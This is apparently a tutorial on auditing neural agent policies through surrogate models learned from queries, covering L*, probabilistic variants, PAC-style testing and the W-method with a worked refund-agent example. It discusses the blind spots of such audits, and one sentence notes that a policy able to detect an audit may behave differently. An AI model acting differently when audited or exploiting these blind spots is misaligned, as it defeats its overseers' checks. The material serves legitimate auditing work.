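# Auditing neural agent policies with surrogate models learned from queries

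## Policies, queries and surrogate models

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In a neural agent, the policy is a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so nobody has written the rule in a form that a person could read and check. An auditor can instead give the policy inputs, record its actions, build a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, that acts the same way, and check the surrogate.

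Methods for building a surrogate model come from three overlapping lines of research. Active automata learning reconstructs a finite-state machine from a system's responses to chosen input sequences. Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers to queries, by any method; security researchers study it mostly as an attack on commercial models. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to copy a policy's recorded actions. With all three, the auditor must still work out what a proof that the surrogate never does some forbidden thing implies about the network.

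### Two neural policies

Cart-pole is a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a small network to do this. The network receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and returns a probability for each of two pushes, left or right. The pole never fell in 100 test runs. This policy has no memory, so the same four numbers always give the same probabilities, whatever happened before.

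In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained policies on six Atari games. Each policy is a recurrent network that carries a memory vector h of 32 numbers from one time step to the next. At step t, the network extracts features fₜ from the screen, chooses the action aₜ = π(hₜ), and updates its memory to hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ). The same screen can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what came before.

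A network's architecture does not show how the network uses such a memory. The Pong policy did not use its memory at all. The Bowling policy ignored the screen, running through a fixed opening sequence of actions and then repeating a loop. Koul and colleagues found this by extracting a finite-state surrogate, and they remark that it is hard to notice by watching the agent play.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such policies, models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A deterministic policy is a function π from S to A, and a stochastic one gives probabilities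 π(a | s). Training aims for a policy with a high expected return, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. When the agent sees only part of the state, as with a single frame of a video game, a good policy may need the whole history of observations, so an auditor has to query it with sequences rather than single inputs.

### Why the weights do not settle the matter

A policy's weights completely determine its behaviour, but it is hard to deduce the behaviour from them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out that in a common type of network, one can multiply the weights leading into a neuron by a positive constant and divide the weights leading out by the same constant without changing what the network computes. Two networks with different weights can therefore behave identically. They also prove that deciding whether two networks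 compute the same function is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known algorithm does it quickly in the worst case.

Verifying a neural policy can be slow even in small practical cases, not only in the worst case. Bastani and colleagues asked how far the state in a seven-input version of Pong can shift before the policy's action changes. They ran Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, on a neural policy at five states. Four runs took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Checking a decision tree for the same game took just under three seconds per state and gave a far more precise answer. These timings are from 2018, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, still describe neural implementations as a challenge for traditional formal analysis.

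A policy network can behave differently from what was intended even when every weight was chosen deliberately. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes every weight of a small policy network, without training. Because an arithmetic slip or a transposed matrix can change the policy, the method also requires the language model to list 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each, and then runs the network on them. A formal check of the whole network follows.

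### Machines that an auditor can check

A surrogate is useful because its form allows an exhaustive check. The simplest such form is the *finite automaton*. It has a finite set of states Q, an input alphabet Σ, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it finishes in a state in F.

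A surrogate for an agent needs to output actions, so a model that only accepts or rejects its input is not enough. A *Mealy machine*, which *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) defines as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, I, O, δ, λ⟩, has no accepting states and adds a set of outputs O and an output function λ. Each transition produces an output, which depends on the current state and the input just read. In a *Moore machine*, the output depends on the state alone. Koul and colleagues extract Moore machines whose states are labelled with actions. Their surrogate for the Atari game Freeway has a single state, labelled "up", because the policy always chooses that action. The choice between the two types is mostly a matter of convenience. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) relies on their equivalence and learns Mealy machines instead of Moore machines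 because its software library handles Mealy machines better.

A *decision tree* has no memory and chooses an action by applying a series of threshold tests to the current input. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, extracted one from a policy for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. One path through the tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The tests are easy to follow, but the features have no obvious meaning because they come from a neural image encoder.

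*Model checking* decides algorithmically whether a finite model satisfies a formally stated property. The user writes the property in a temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, Manganaris and colleagues require a robot never to be in the conference room while the room is in use. The model checker explores every possible execution of the model and either confirms the property or returns a trace that violates it. Falsification, the weaker alternative, searches for an input that violates the property and proves nothing if it finds none. Continuous state spaces have infinitely many states to visit, so for decision trees over such spaces, Bastani and colleagues express whether the property holds as a logical formula and give it to a constraint solver.

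### The inference from surrogate to policy

An audit through a surrogate is an argument with two premises:

1. The surrogate has property P.
2. The surrogate agrees with the policy.
3. So the policy has property P.

In *Black Box Checking* (1999), Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis posed the underlying problem for hardware and software in general. Model checking examines a known design, while testing examines an implementation whose structure is unknown. They wanted to test whether such an implementation satisfies given properties.

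The first premise can be checked by computation, but a property of the agent's behaviour over time usually depends on the environment too, so the checker needs a model of both. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree never loses at Atari Pong because they had no model of the game's dynamics, so they proved it for their own simplified version of Pong. Their safety proof for cart-pole covers ten time steps of a linear approximation. The person who runs the check can at least see these limits.

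The second premise is the difficult one to support, because it covers the network's behavior on every relevant input and the auditor has only a finite number of recorded answers.

If P concerns what happens when a deterministic policy runs from some set of starting states, the argument requires the surrogate and the policy to agree on every state that the surrogate can reach from those starting states. They may differ elsewhere. Both begin in the same state, take the same action and face the same possible next states, and the same holds at each later step, so the policy never leaves the states on which they agree. Agreement on nearly every reachable state is not enough, because one disagreement can send the policy into states where the two have not been compared. For a policy with memory, the same argument applies to histories of observations instead of states.

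It is much easier to confirm that a policy violates P than that it satisfies P. If the model checker finds a trace on which the surrogate violates P, the auditor can replay it on the policy. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) proposes this for communication protocols, using a learned Mealy machine as the surrogate and replaying the trace on the live system. If the live system fails in the same way, the fault is real, however inaccurate the surrogate is. If it doesn't, the surrogate is wrong on that trace, which can help to correct it. When the checker finds no violation, the auditor has no trace to replay, and the conclusion that the policy satisfies P depends entirely on premise 2.

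### Queries and levels of access

Automata learning uses two kinds of query to gather evidence that a model agrees with a system. In a *membership query*, sometimes called an output query, the learner gives the system a chosen input sequence and records its response. An *equivalence query* tests whether a complete candidate model, the *hypothesis*, agrees with the system on every input. If it does not, the query returns a *counterexample*, an input sequence on which the two differ. L*, the classic learning algorithm, needs both kinds.

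A neural network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher for L*. They answered each membership query by running the network on the sequence. They judged exact equivalence queries likely to be intractable, so they used an approximation and warned that a successful finish does not guarantee that the automaton and network are equivalent. Another substitute is conformance testing, which runs a computed set of test sequences to decide whether a system matches a finite-state model. The strength of the audit depends on the substitute, because an equivalence query asks whether premise 2 holds.

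The queries an auditor can make also depend on access. With the least access, the auditor has only recorded traces, the sequences of observations and actions from past runs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the example of a company that deploys another firm's model and holds the logs, prompts and tool calls but not the weights. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines from traces of language-model agents. Traces contain no information about situations that never arose, and an auditor who has only traces cannot create those situations.

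Membership queries, in which the auditor chooses the input sequence, require a *reset*, a way to return the system to its initial state before each sequence. This is easy for a network on the auditor's own computer but may be impossible for a deployed agent that has already sent emails and changed files. Automata theory offers a partial remedy. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* follows Rivest and Schapire in using a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. The learner then knows the machine's current state, but cannot choose which state that will be.

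Internal states give an auditor the most information. Weiss and colleagues, like Koul and colleagues, read the network's memory vector directly, which helps to locate distinctions that rarely show in the outputs. Outside auditors seldom have this access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs, and have days rather than weeks to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access is at the developer's discretion. The meaning of "grey-box", the label for intermediate access, varies between sources. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internals, while *AI Forensics* uses it for logs and tool-call records with no view of the internals.

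### Fidelity, reward and equivalence

The *fidelity* of a surrogate π̂ to a policy π is the probability that they choose the same action, π̂(x) = π(x), for an input x drawn from a stated distribution D. In practice, one estimates it as the share of inputs in a finite sample on which the two agree. When actions are continuous, exact matches hardly ever occur, and *ORCAID* (2026) instead measures the mean squared error between the two outputs.

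A surrogate's fidelity to a policy is defined relative to a distribution of inputs. The *audit distribution*, from which the auditor draws queries, can differ from the inputs met in deployment, and a policy that can detect an audit may behave differently on the two. High fidelity can also be uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man policies that Qian and colleagues studied took the same action throughout its recorded games, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly disregard this result.

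Matching a policy's reward is different from matching its actions. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Qian and colleagues copied one policy with a decision tree and with logistic regression. The tree agreed with the policy on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed on 73.0% and earned 198.4%. They conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That seems right for someone who wants a readable controller, but an auditor needs the opposite priority. A copy that lands the craft better than the original has left out some of the mistakes the audit is meant to find.

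Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the surrogate that agrees more often with the best policy earns far less reward. An agent moves along a corridor. Under the best policy, it walks left and steps down at one particular cell to collect a reward of T, where T is the number of time steps. A surrogate that always goes left differs from the best policy only in that cell but earns nothing, while one that always goes right differs almost everywhere and earns T − α, where α is less than 1.

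*Exact equivalence* requires that π̂(x) = π(x) for every x in the domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts it with "empirical fidelity", agreement on a finite set of points, and notes that various intermediate standards exist. The difference matters in the Atari game Breakout, where the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The network of Koul and colleagues pressed it, but their finite-state surrogate waited until the game timed out, scoring between 377 and 423 against the network's 773. That situation is rare, so a test on randomly drawn frames would probably have missed the failure.

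Two models can also choose the same actions for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions to see when an open model can stand in for a closed one. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for the log-odds of their answers, but 0.45 for the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt. If P is a claim about which part of the input drives a decision, fidelity on the decisions is the wrong evidence for it.

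### Auditing a policy and replacing it

A verified surrogate can be used to audit the original policy, by drawing conclusions about it, or to replace it. Only the audit needs premise 2. In a replacement, the surrogate that was verified is also the policy that acts, so it doesn't need to resemble the network as long as it does the job.

Bastani and colleagues wanted a decision tree that could replace the network. They extracted a tree with 31 nodes for their simplified Pong, and the solver found that the paddle can jitter and miss the ball if the ball starts close to one side. They added one node to the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Given the model of the game, this is a complete argument for deploying the tree, but it achieves very little as an audit of the network. The fault did not occur in the network, and they concede in a footnote that they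 cannot know whether the network has other faults.

The literature on interpretable policies often doesn't distinguish between understanding a surrogate and understanding the policy it approximates. Qian and colleagues wanted to make neural policies more trustworthy, and asked 50 people to predict actions from a decision tree and rate their trust in it. But they scored the predictions against the tree's own outputs. Good results on such a test would show that people understand the tree, but would show that they understand the neural policy only to the extent that the tree agrees with it.

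A surrogate also cannot always replace the policy it models. For cart-pole, a tree with three nodes earns the full reward, so there is little reason to keep the network. The machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* can predict a language-model agent's next step or flag a run that is likely to fail, but they cannot do the agent's work. The language model therefore has to stay, and a property proved of the machine can be attributed to the agent only as far as the evidence shows that the two agree.

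## Theory: learning a finite-state surrogate with L*

L* learns a finite-state machine exactly if a teacher can answer its membership and equivalence queries. Dana Angluin published the algorithm in 1987 for automata that accept or reject strings. According to *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021), it still dominates the field. When L* stops, the surrogate and the policy agree on every input sequence, so premise 2 of the audit holds. Auditors of neural policies can only approximate equivalence queries, but we assume exact answers for now.

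### An agent with a hidden fault

A customer-service agent that handles refunds receives three inputs: v (the user has passed an identity check), r (the user requests a refund) and x (the session resets). It answers r with "pay" or "refuse", and v and x with "ok". A user who has passed the check stays verified until the next x. The designers want the agent to pay only verified users, but the trained policy also pays an unverified user's third consecutive request, and then starts counting again.

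The auditor knows nothing about this exception, but can return the agent to its initial state, send it any sequence of the three inputs and read the outputs.

### The observation table

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an *observation table*. Each row is labeled with an input sequence s that brings the agent into some state, and each column with a continuation e. The cell in row s and column e holds the agent's outputs for e after it has processed s. To fill the cell, the learner resets the agent and sends s followed by e.

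The upper rows, a set called S, stand for the states found so far. The lower rows extend each sequence in S by one input, and show where the transitions lead. In the version for Mealy machines that Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, works through, S starts with only the empty sequence ε, and the columns start with the single inputs. Columns v and x contain "ok" everywhere for the refund agent, so only column r matters:

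| Row | Part of table | Output to r |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | refuse |
| v | lower | pay |
| r | lower | refuse |
| x | lower | refuse |

A table is *closed* if every lower row equals some upper row. This one isn't, because no upper row contains "pay", so the transition on v has no target state. The learner moves v to the upper part and adds vv, vr and vx below. Their outputs to r are pay, pay and refuse. Each matches an upper row, so the table is now closed.

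The learner can then build a hypothesis. Each distinct upper row becomes a state, and the row for ε is the initial state. From the state for row s, input i leads to the state whose row equals the row for si, and the output comes from column i of row s. For the refund agent, this gives an unverified state in which the machine refuses refunds and a verified state in which it pays them. Input v leads to the verified state and x leads back.

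That is the rule the designers intended. The machine reproduces all 21 cells of the table, and a model checker would confirm that it never pays an unverified user, but the policy itself violates this property.

### Handling the counterexample

The learner submits the two-state machine as an equivalence query and receives the counterexample rrr. The policy outputs refuse, refuse, pay, while the hypothesis outputs refuse three times. Of the 27 input sequences of length three, the two differ only on this one, and they agree on all shorter sequences. Angluin's definition of the equivalence query lets the teacher return any counterexample, not just the shortest, so vxrrr would have been equally valid.

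In Angluin's version of L*, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, here r, rr and rrr. Rows ε and r are now equal, since the agent refuses the next request after either. But extending both with r gives rows r and rr, which differ because the agent refuses the next request after r and pays after rr. A table is *consistent* if any two equal upper rows remain equal when the same input extends both, so this table is inconsistent. The learner repairs it by putting the input that exposed the difference (r) in front of the label of the column where the difference appeared (also r) and adding the result, rr, as a new column.

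| Upper row | Outputs to r | Outputs to rr | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | refuse | refuse, refuse | A: unverified, no requests yet |
| r | refuse | refuse, pay | B: unverified, one refusal |
| rr | pay | pay, refuse | C: unverified, two refusals |
| v | pay | pay, pay | D: verified |
| rrr | refuse | refuse, refuse | A again |

The table now has four distinct upper rows. It is also closed and consistent, and the new hypothesis has four states:

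| State | Input v | Input r | Input x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ok, go to D | refuse, go to B | ok, stay in A |
| B | ok, go to D | refuse, go to C | ok, go to A |
| C | ok, go to D | pay, go to A | ok, go to A |
| D | ok, stay in D | pay, stay in D | ok, go to A |

This time the equivalence query returns "yes". A model checker finds the path from A through B to C that ends in a payment to an unverified user, and the auditor can replay rrr on the agent to confirm that it makes the payment.

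### Why distinct rows are distinct states

Two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, extended from accepting automata to machines with outputs, implies that the smallest machine for a given behaviour has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine reproduces the behaviour.

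The columns of the table are a finite sample of the possible continuations. If two rows differ, some continuation separates the two histories, so no correct machine can be in the same state after both. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, uses this argument to prove that the learner never finds more states than the smallest correct machine has. Equal rows don't prove that two histories lead to the same state, so a deterministic learner can treat two different states as one. For example, rows ε and r were equal in the first table only because it had no column rr.

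The number of states, n, depends on how many histories the policy treats differently, not on the size of its memory. The Freeway policy of Koul and colleagues needed only one state. But even an agent with a simple rule may have no equivalent finite machine. For example, an agent that pays whenever the user has made at least as many purchases as refund requests must track the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit, so L* would keep finding new states.

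### How many queries it takes

Suppose the policy has n states and k possible inputs, and the longest counterexample has length m. The learner starts with one state and adds at least one more after each failed equivalence query. At most n − 1 equivalence queries can therefore fail, so the learner needs at most n in total, and it needed two for the refund agent.

The number of membership queries is roughly the number of cells. In Angluin's version, each counterexample can add m sequences to S, so S can grow to n + m(n − 1) sequences. Each of these has k extensions in the lower part, and the table for an accepting automaton needs at most n columns, so the total is of order kmn². *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) counts up to 1 + m(n − 1) columns for a variant that adds suffixes of the counterexample as columns, which leads to the same order.

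Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, found a way to use a counterexample with fewer queries. Their learner replaces a prefix of the counterexample with the row label of the state that the hypothesis reaches after that prefix, and sends the result to the system. The last output contradicts the hypothesis when nothing is replaced and agrees with it when everything but the last input is replaced, so at some point replacing one more input changes the last output. A binary search finds that point with about log₂ m queries, and the part of the counterexample after it becomes a new column.

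The full sequence rrr ends in "pay". The two-state hypothesis is still in its initial state after the first r, so the learner replaces that r with ε and sends rr, which ends in "refuse". Removing the first r changes the final output, so the learner adds the remaining rr as a column. The consistency check found the same column, but here the learner does not have to add rrr and its prefixes to S. Closing the table then yields the same four states with 13 rows instead of 16.

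With this change, the number of membership queries falls to order kn² + n log m. For n = 100 states, k = 10 inputs and a counterexample of length m = 1,000, Angluin's expression comes to 100 million and Rivest and Schapire's to about 101,000, ignoring constant factors. The reduction matters in practice because random testing is likely to produce long counterexamples.

### Kearns–Vazirani, TTT and L#

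L* fills every column for every row, even when one column would identify the state. Kearns and Vazirani replaced the table with a *discrimination tree*, in which each internal node holds a continuation and each leaf holds a state. The learner places a new history by following the branches that match the agent's outputs. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that this method makes only the queries that distinguish between states. For the refund agent, the outputs to rr differ across all four states, so one test can place any history, while the table uses four columns. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems* (2017) reports that on verification problems this method usually needed a few more equivalence queries than Rivest and Schapire's but far fewer membership queries.

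Counterexamples often contain long stretches that do not help separate any states. The TTT algorithm improves the tree by discarding these stretches and storing only the new information. Its memory use is provably optimal.

Vaandrager and colleagues' L# stores all observations in one tree of input sequences, rather than in a table or discrimination tree. It looks for pairs of nodes that are *apart*, meaning that their recorded outputs to some continuation differ. The known states are a set of nodes that are all apart from one another. For each node one step beyond them, the learner makes queries until the node either matches only one known state or is apart from them all, which makes it a new state. The worst-case number of queries has the same order as for Rivest and Schapire's algorithm.

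In practice L# needed far fewer membership queries. Vaandrager and colleagues tested it on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states, and it used between kn and 4kn. But when they also counted the test inputs used in place of equivalence queries, all the algorithms they compared performed about equally well, probably because testing made up most of the total. An auditor therefore gains little from a better learner, because most of the effort goes into checking premise 2.

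Size also limits what can be learned. Their prototype learned machines with hundreds of states but failed on one with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, whose tree would have needed about 25 million nodes. Learning also takes longer when the system responds slowly. Muškardin reports about 260 seconds to learn a three-state model of a messaging protocol, compared with about one second for a simulated machine with 2,000 states. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) extends L# to automata that must distinguish two sets of sequences but may accept or reject any others.

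### Policies that act at random

All these algorithms assume that the same input sequence always produces the same outputs. If a policy samples its actions, one answer is not enough to fill a table cell. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adapted L* to such systems, and Muškardin later developed a version for stochastic Mealy machines. The learner repeats each query and records how often each output occurs. Row labels include past outputs as well as inputs. The method assumes that the current state, input and output together determine the next state.

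Two rows now almost never contain identical numbers, so the learner needs a statistical test to decide whether they could represent the same state. One test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose that output o occurs f₁ times in n₁ trials after one history, and f₂ times in n₂ trials after another. The test treats the histories as different if

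|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where α sets how strict the test is.

This can take many queries. Suppose the refund agent pays an unverified user's third request only one time in ten. The learner can separate that state from the initial one, in which the agent never pays, only if the observed gap of 0.1 exceeds the threshold. With α = 0.05, this takes 738 trials of each history. If the agent pays one time in a hundred, it takes about 74,000 of each.

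Simply catching the agent making a forbidden payment takes far fewer queries. If it pays one time in a hundred, 299 repetitions of rrr give a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment. But the auditor has to know that rrr is worth repeating, and the reason for running L* is to find such sequences.

The choice of test also affects the surrogate. Muškardin gives an example with a faulty coffee machine, in which about 5% of trials fail after one history (7 of 154) and about 20% after another (16 of 81). The Hoeffding test treats the two histories as the same state. Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares all the outputs in a cell at once, separates them. However, it needs more data and can be unreliable when a system is nearly deterministic or some outputs are rare, as is the case for an agent with a rare fault.

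Grouping rows in this way can also be ambiguous, because row 1 may pass the test with row 2, and row 2 with row 3, while rows 1 and 3 fail it. Muškardin's learner picks the most frequently observed row as the representative of a state, assigns to that state all the rows that pass the test with it, and repeats this with the remaining rows. The surrogate's states therefore depend partly on the sampling and on this order of selection. Chance differences in a finite sample can also split one state into two, so the guarantee that every state is real no longer holds.

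### Policies that output probabilities

An auditor who can read the policy's action probabilities can fill each cell with one query instead of estimating them. The auditor still has to decide when two probability distributions count as the same. Exact equality is usually too strict for a neural network, since tiny numerical differences could produce an enormous number of states.

An alternative is to treat distributions as similar if no probability differs by more than some threshold. *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) shows that this kind of similarity is not transitive. With a threshold of 0.15, a probability of 0.4 is similar to 0.5, and 0.5 is similar to 0.6, but 0.4 is not similar to 0.6. The paper also constructs a language model whose next-symbol probability switches irregularly between 0.4 and 0.6. A one-state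 model that always gives 0.5 is within the threshold everywhere, so it would be a good enough surrogate. But the irregular model has infinitely many histories of which no two are similar, so a learner that groups histories by similarity could never finish.

Their solution is to start from an equivalence relation E on distributions, which is transitive by definition. For a language model M, which maps each string to a probability distribution over the next symbol, they define two strings u and u′ as congruent if

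M(uw) =_E M(u′w) for every string w.

This is the Myhill–Nerode relation with "the same distribution up to E" in place of "the same answer". It divides all strings into classes without arbitrary choices. If the number of classes is finite, their version of L* stops and returns the smallest machine that matches the model up to E. The definition doesn't require the output to be a next symbol, so it also applies to a policy that outputs action probabilities.

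The auditor's choice of E determines which faults the surrogate can show. The auditor can divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treat two distributions as equivalent if their corresponding probabilities fall in the same intervals. Those probabilities then differ by at most 1/κ. With κ = 3, though, an agent that pays unverified users 30% of the time is equivalent to one that pays them 1% of the time.

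Another option is to compare only the most probable action, but this can miss a forbidden payment with a probability of 0.49. Carrasco and colleagues also consider comparing which symbols have a probability above zero. That would suit a rule that something must never happen, but the usual output layer of a neural network gives every action a nonzero probability, so the comparison is informative only if the agent's sampling rule excludes unlikely actions.

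### What the input alphabet leaves out

A real refund agent reads messages rather than the symbols v, r and x, so to apply L* the auditor needs a *mapper*, a program between the learner and the agent. It turns each abstract input into a concrete one, for example r into "Please refund my last order", and sorts the agent's replies into a few abstract outputs. Muškardin describes the same arrangement for network protocols, where a connection request can carry an unlimited variety of messages, user names and settings. The tester either fixes one configuration or picks a few representative ones. Without this reduction the learner might never finish, because it has to try every input in every state.

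L* then learns the agent and the mapper together. Suppose the agent also pays anyone who claims to have a manager's approval. If the mapper always sends the same sentence for r, the learner never observes this behaviour. Even a perfect answer to the equivalence query would not reveal it, because the query covers only sequences of v, r and x as the mapper words them. The four-state machine would be exactly right about those sequences, but a proof that it pays nobody else would not cover people who claim a manager's approval.

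Abstracting outputs can hide faults in the same way. If the agent refuses a refund but issues store credit of the same value, and the mapper records this as "refuse", the credit does not appear in the surrogate and a model checker cannot find it.

The auditor can get some warning of a poor abstraction by having the mapper vary its wording at random. If the agent treats two wordings of r differently, the same abstract sequence will sometimes produce different outputs, and a deterministic policy will seem random. Muškardin notes that apparent randomness can come from an imprecise abstraction or a bug in the system. Either would be worth investigating. But varying the wording means the auditor has to repeat queries, as with a stochastic policy, and will see the difference only if the mapper happens to produce a wording that the agent treats differently.

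## Theory: substitutes for the equivalence query

L* learned an exact model of the refund agent because its second equivalence query returned a correct "yes". Nobody can give that answer for a neural policy, so auditors have to use weaker substitutes, usually random sampling or conformance testing. Black-box checking combines either one with a model checker to focus the search on the property the auditor cares about.

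### Why no finite set of tests is enough

Vaandrager and Melse (2024) show in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite test suite can be complete without further assumptions. They argue that if an auditor's longest test has N inputs, a policy that behaves exactly like the hypothesis for the first N inputs and differently afterwards will pass every test. In tutorial slides on testing, Peleska calls this the time-bomb problem, in which a system may work properly for an unknown number of loops and then fail, for instance when a counter overflows.

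The question becomes decidable if the auditor knows the maximum number of states, as Muškardin points out. Every network on a real computer has a maximum, but it is far too large to help. For example, the Atari policies of Koul and colleagues have a memory of 32 numbers. Stored at 32 bits each, these can take 2¹⁰²⁴ values, or about 10³⁰⁸. An auditor with access to the network's internal states can make a more informed search for counterexamples, but that search is also approximate.

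### Random sampling

The simplest substitute is to draw input sequences at random, run each on both the hypothesis and the policy, and return the first one on which they differ. If they agree on every sequence drawn, the learner stops.

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1987) compares equivalence queries with a weaker standard that this procedure can meet. Leslie Valiant had introduced that standard, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a few years earlier. "Approximately" means that the hypothesis and the policy differ with probability at most e on a sequence drawn from some distribution D. "Probably" means that the procedure accepts a worse hypothesis with probability at most d.

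*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) explains the sample size with the example of an inspector who checks a few random items from a large shipment. If the hypothesis differs from the policy with probability greater than e, one random test misses the difference with probability below 1 − e. All q independent tests miss it with probability below (1 − e)^q, which is at most exp(−eq).

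The learner may need many equivalence queries, and each one is a new chance to accept a bad hypothesis. With a 5% risk at every query, the total risk over ten queries could reach 40%. To prevent this, the auditor allows the i-th query a risk of only d/2ⁱ. These risks add up to no more than d, however many queries there are. Setting exp(−eq) equal to d/2ⁱ and solving for q gives the number of tests for the i-th query:

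qᵢ = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2), rounded up.

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first query takes 369 tests and the tenth takes 993. Raising confidence by cutting d from 0.05 to 0.0001 adds only about 620 tests to each query. Improving accuracy takes far more tests, because their number is proportional to 1/e, so cutting e by the same factor would multiply it by 500.

The formula doesn't depend on the policy's size, architecture or number of states, so it works for any system that answers queries. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) used it with a transformer, for which an earlier check designed for recurrent networks was not available.

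If the surrogate satisfies a property, the guarantee also bounds how often the policy violates it. For example, if the surrogate never makes a forbidden payment, it differs from the policy on every sequence where the policy makes one. So unless the sampling was unlucky, the policy makes a forbidden payment on at most a fraction e of the sequences from D.

The auditor could reach the same conclusion about a single property without a surrogate. If 299 random sequences sent straight to the policy produce no forbidden payment, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. The surrogate's advantage is that one guarantee covers every property of its outputs, including properties nobody has thought of yet.

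### The guarantee holds only on the distribution sampled

Input sequences can have any length, so there are infinitely many, and no distribution can give them all a substantial probability. For any distribution D and any e, there is a length beyond which all sequences have a total probability below e. A policy could do anything on those longer sequences and still meet the standard.

Short inputs can be just as rare. Chen and colleagues describe a program that takes a certain branch only if two 64-bit integers are both zero, which has probability 2⁻¹²⁸ when inputs are uniformly random. They therefore sample with a tool that analyzes the program's code and looks for inputs that lead down new paths. This reaches rare branches more often, but the guarantee then applies to the tool's own searches. If someone ran the tool again with the same settings, the chance of it finding an error would probably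 be less than e.

A network can make errors outside the sampled domain, as da Silva and Yovine found with a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. The standard version of their learner assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced string, without querying it. This version extracted exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. But when they tested the transformer on the 78 unbalanced strings that came up during learning, it accepted 33. Sampling could not reveal these errors because it tested the hypothesis against the assumed answers.

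Even when deployment inputs follow the audit distribution, a small error rate can mean many errors. If an agent runs a billion times, e = 0.01 allows it to depart from the surrogate in 10 million runs. With e = 10⁻⁶, the first query takes 3.7 million tests, and the agent may still depart from the surrogate in 1,000 runs. To reduce the expected number of departures to one, the auditor needs e = 10⁻⁹ and 3.7 billion tests, which is several times the number of runs. At one second per test, this would take about 117 years.

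Not every departure is harmful, and the true error rate may be far below e, but the tests can't show that it is. If users deliberately look for the fault, their inputs will not follow the audit distribution.

### The W-method

Conformance testing replaces the random sequences with computed ones. Its classic form is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact account of it.

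Each test has three parts. The first comes from the *transition cover*, which contains, for each state of the hypothesis, a sequence leading to that state (its *access sequence*) followed by each possible input. The second is a *middle word*, any sequence of up to k inputs, including none. The third comes from the *characterising set*, a set of sequences chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis give different outputs on at least one of them.

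For the two-state hypothesis of the refund agent, the access sequences are ε for the unverified state and v for the verified one. The characterising set needs only r, because the agent responds to it by refusing in one state and paying in the other. With k = 0, the suite is rr, xr, vvr, vrr and vxr. The construction also produces vr, but this is the beginning of vrr, and Vaandrager and Melse note that such a test need not be run separately.

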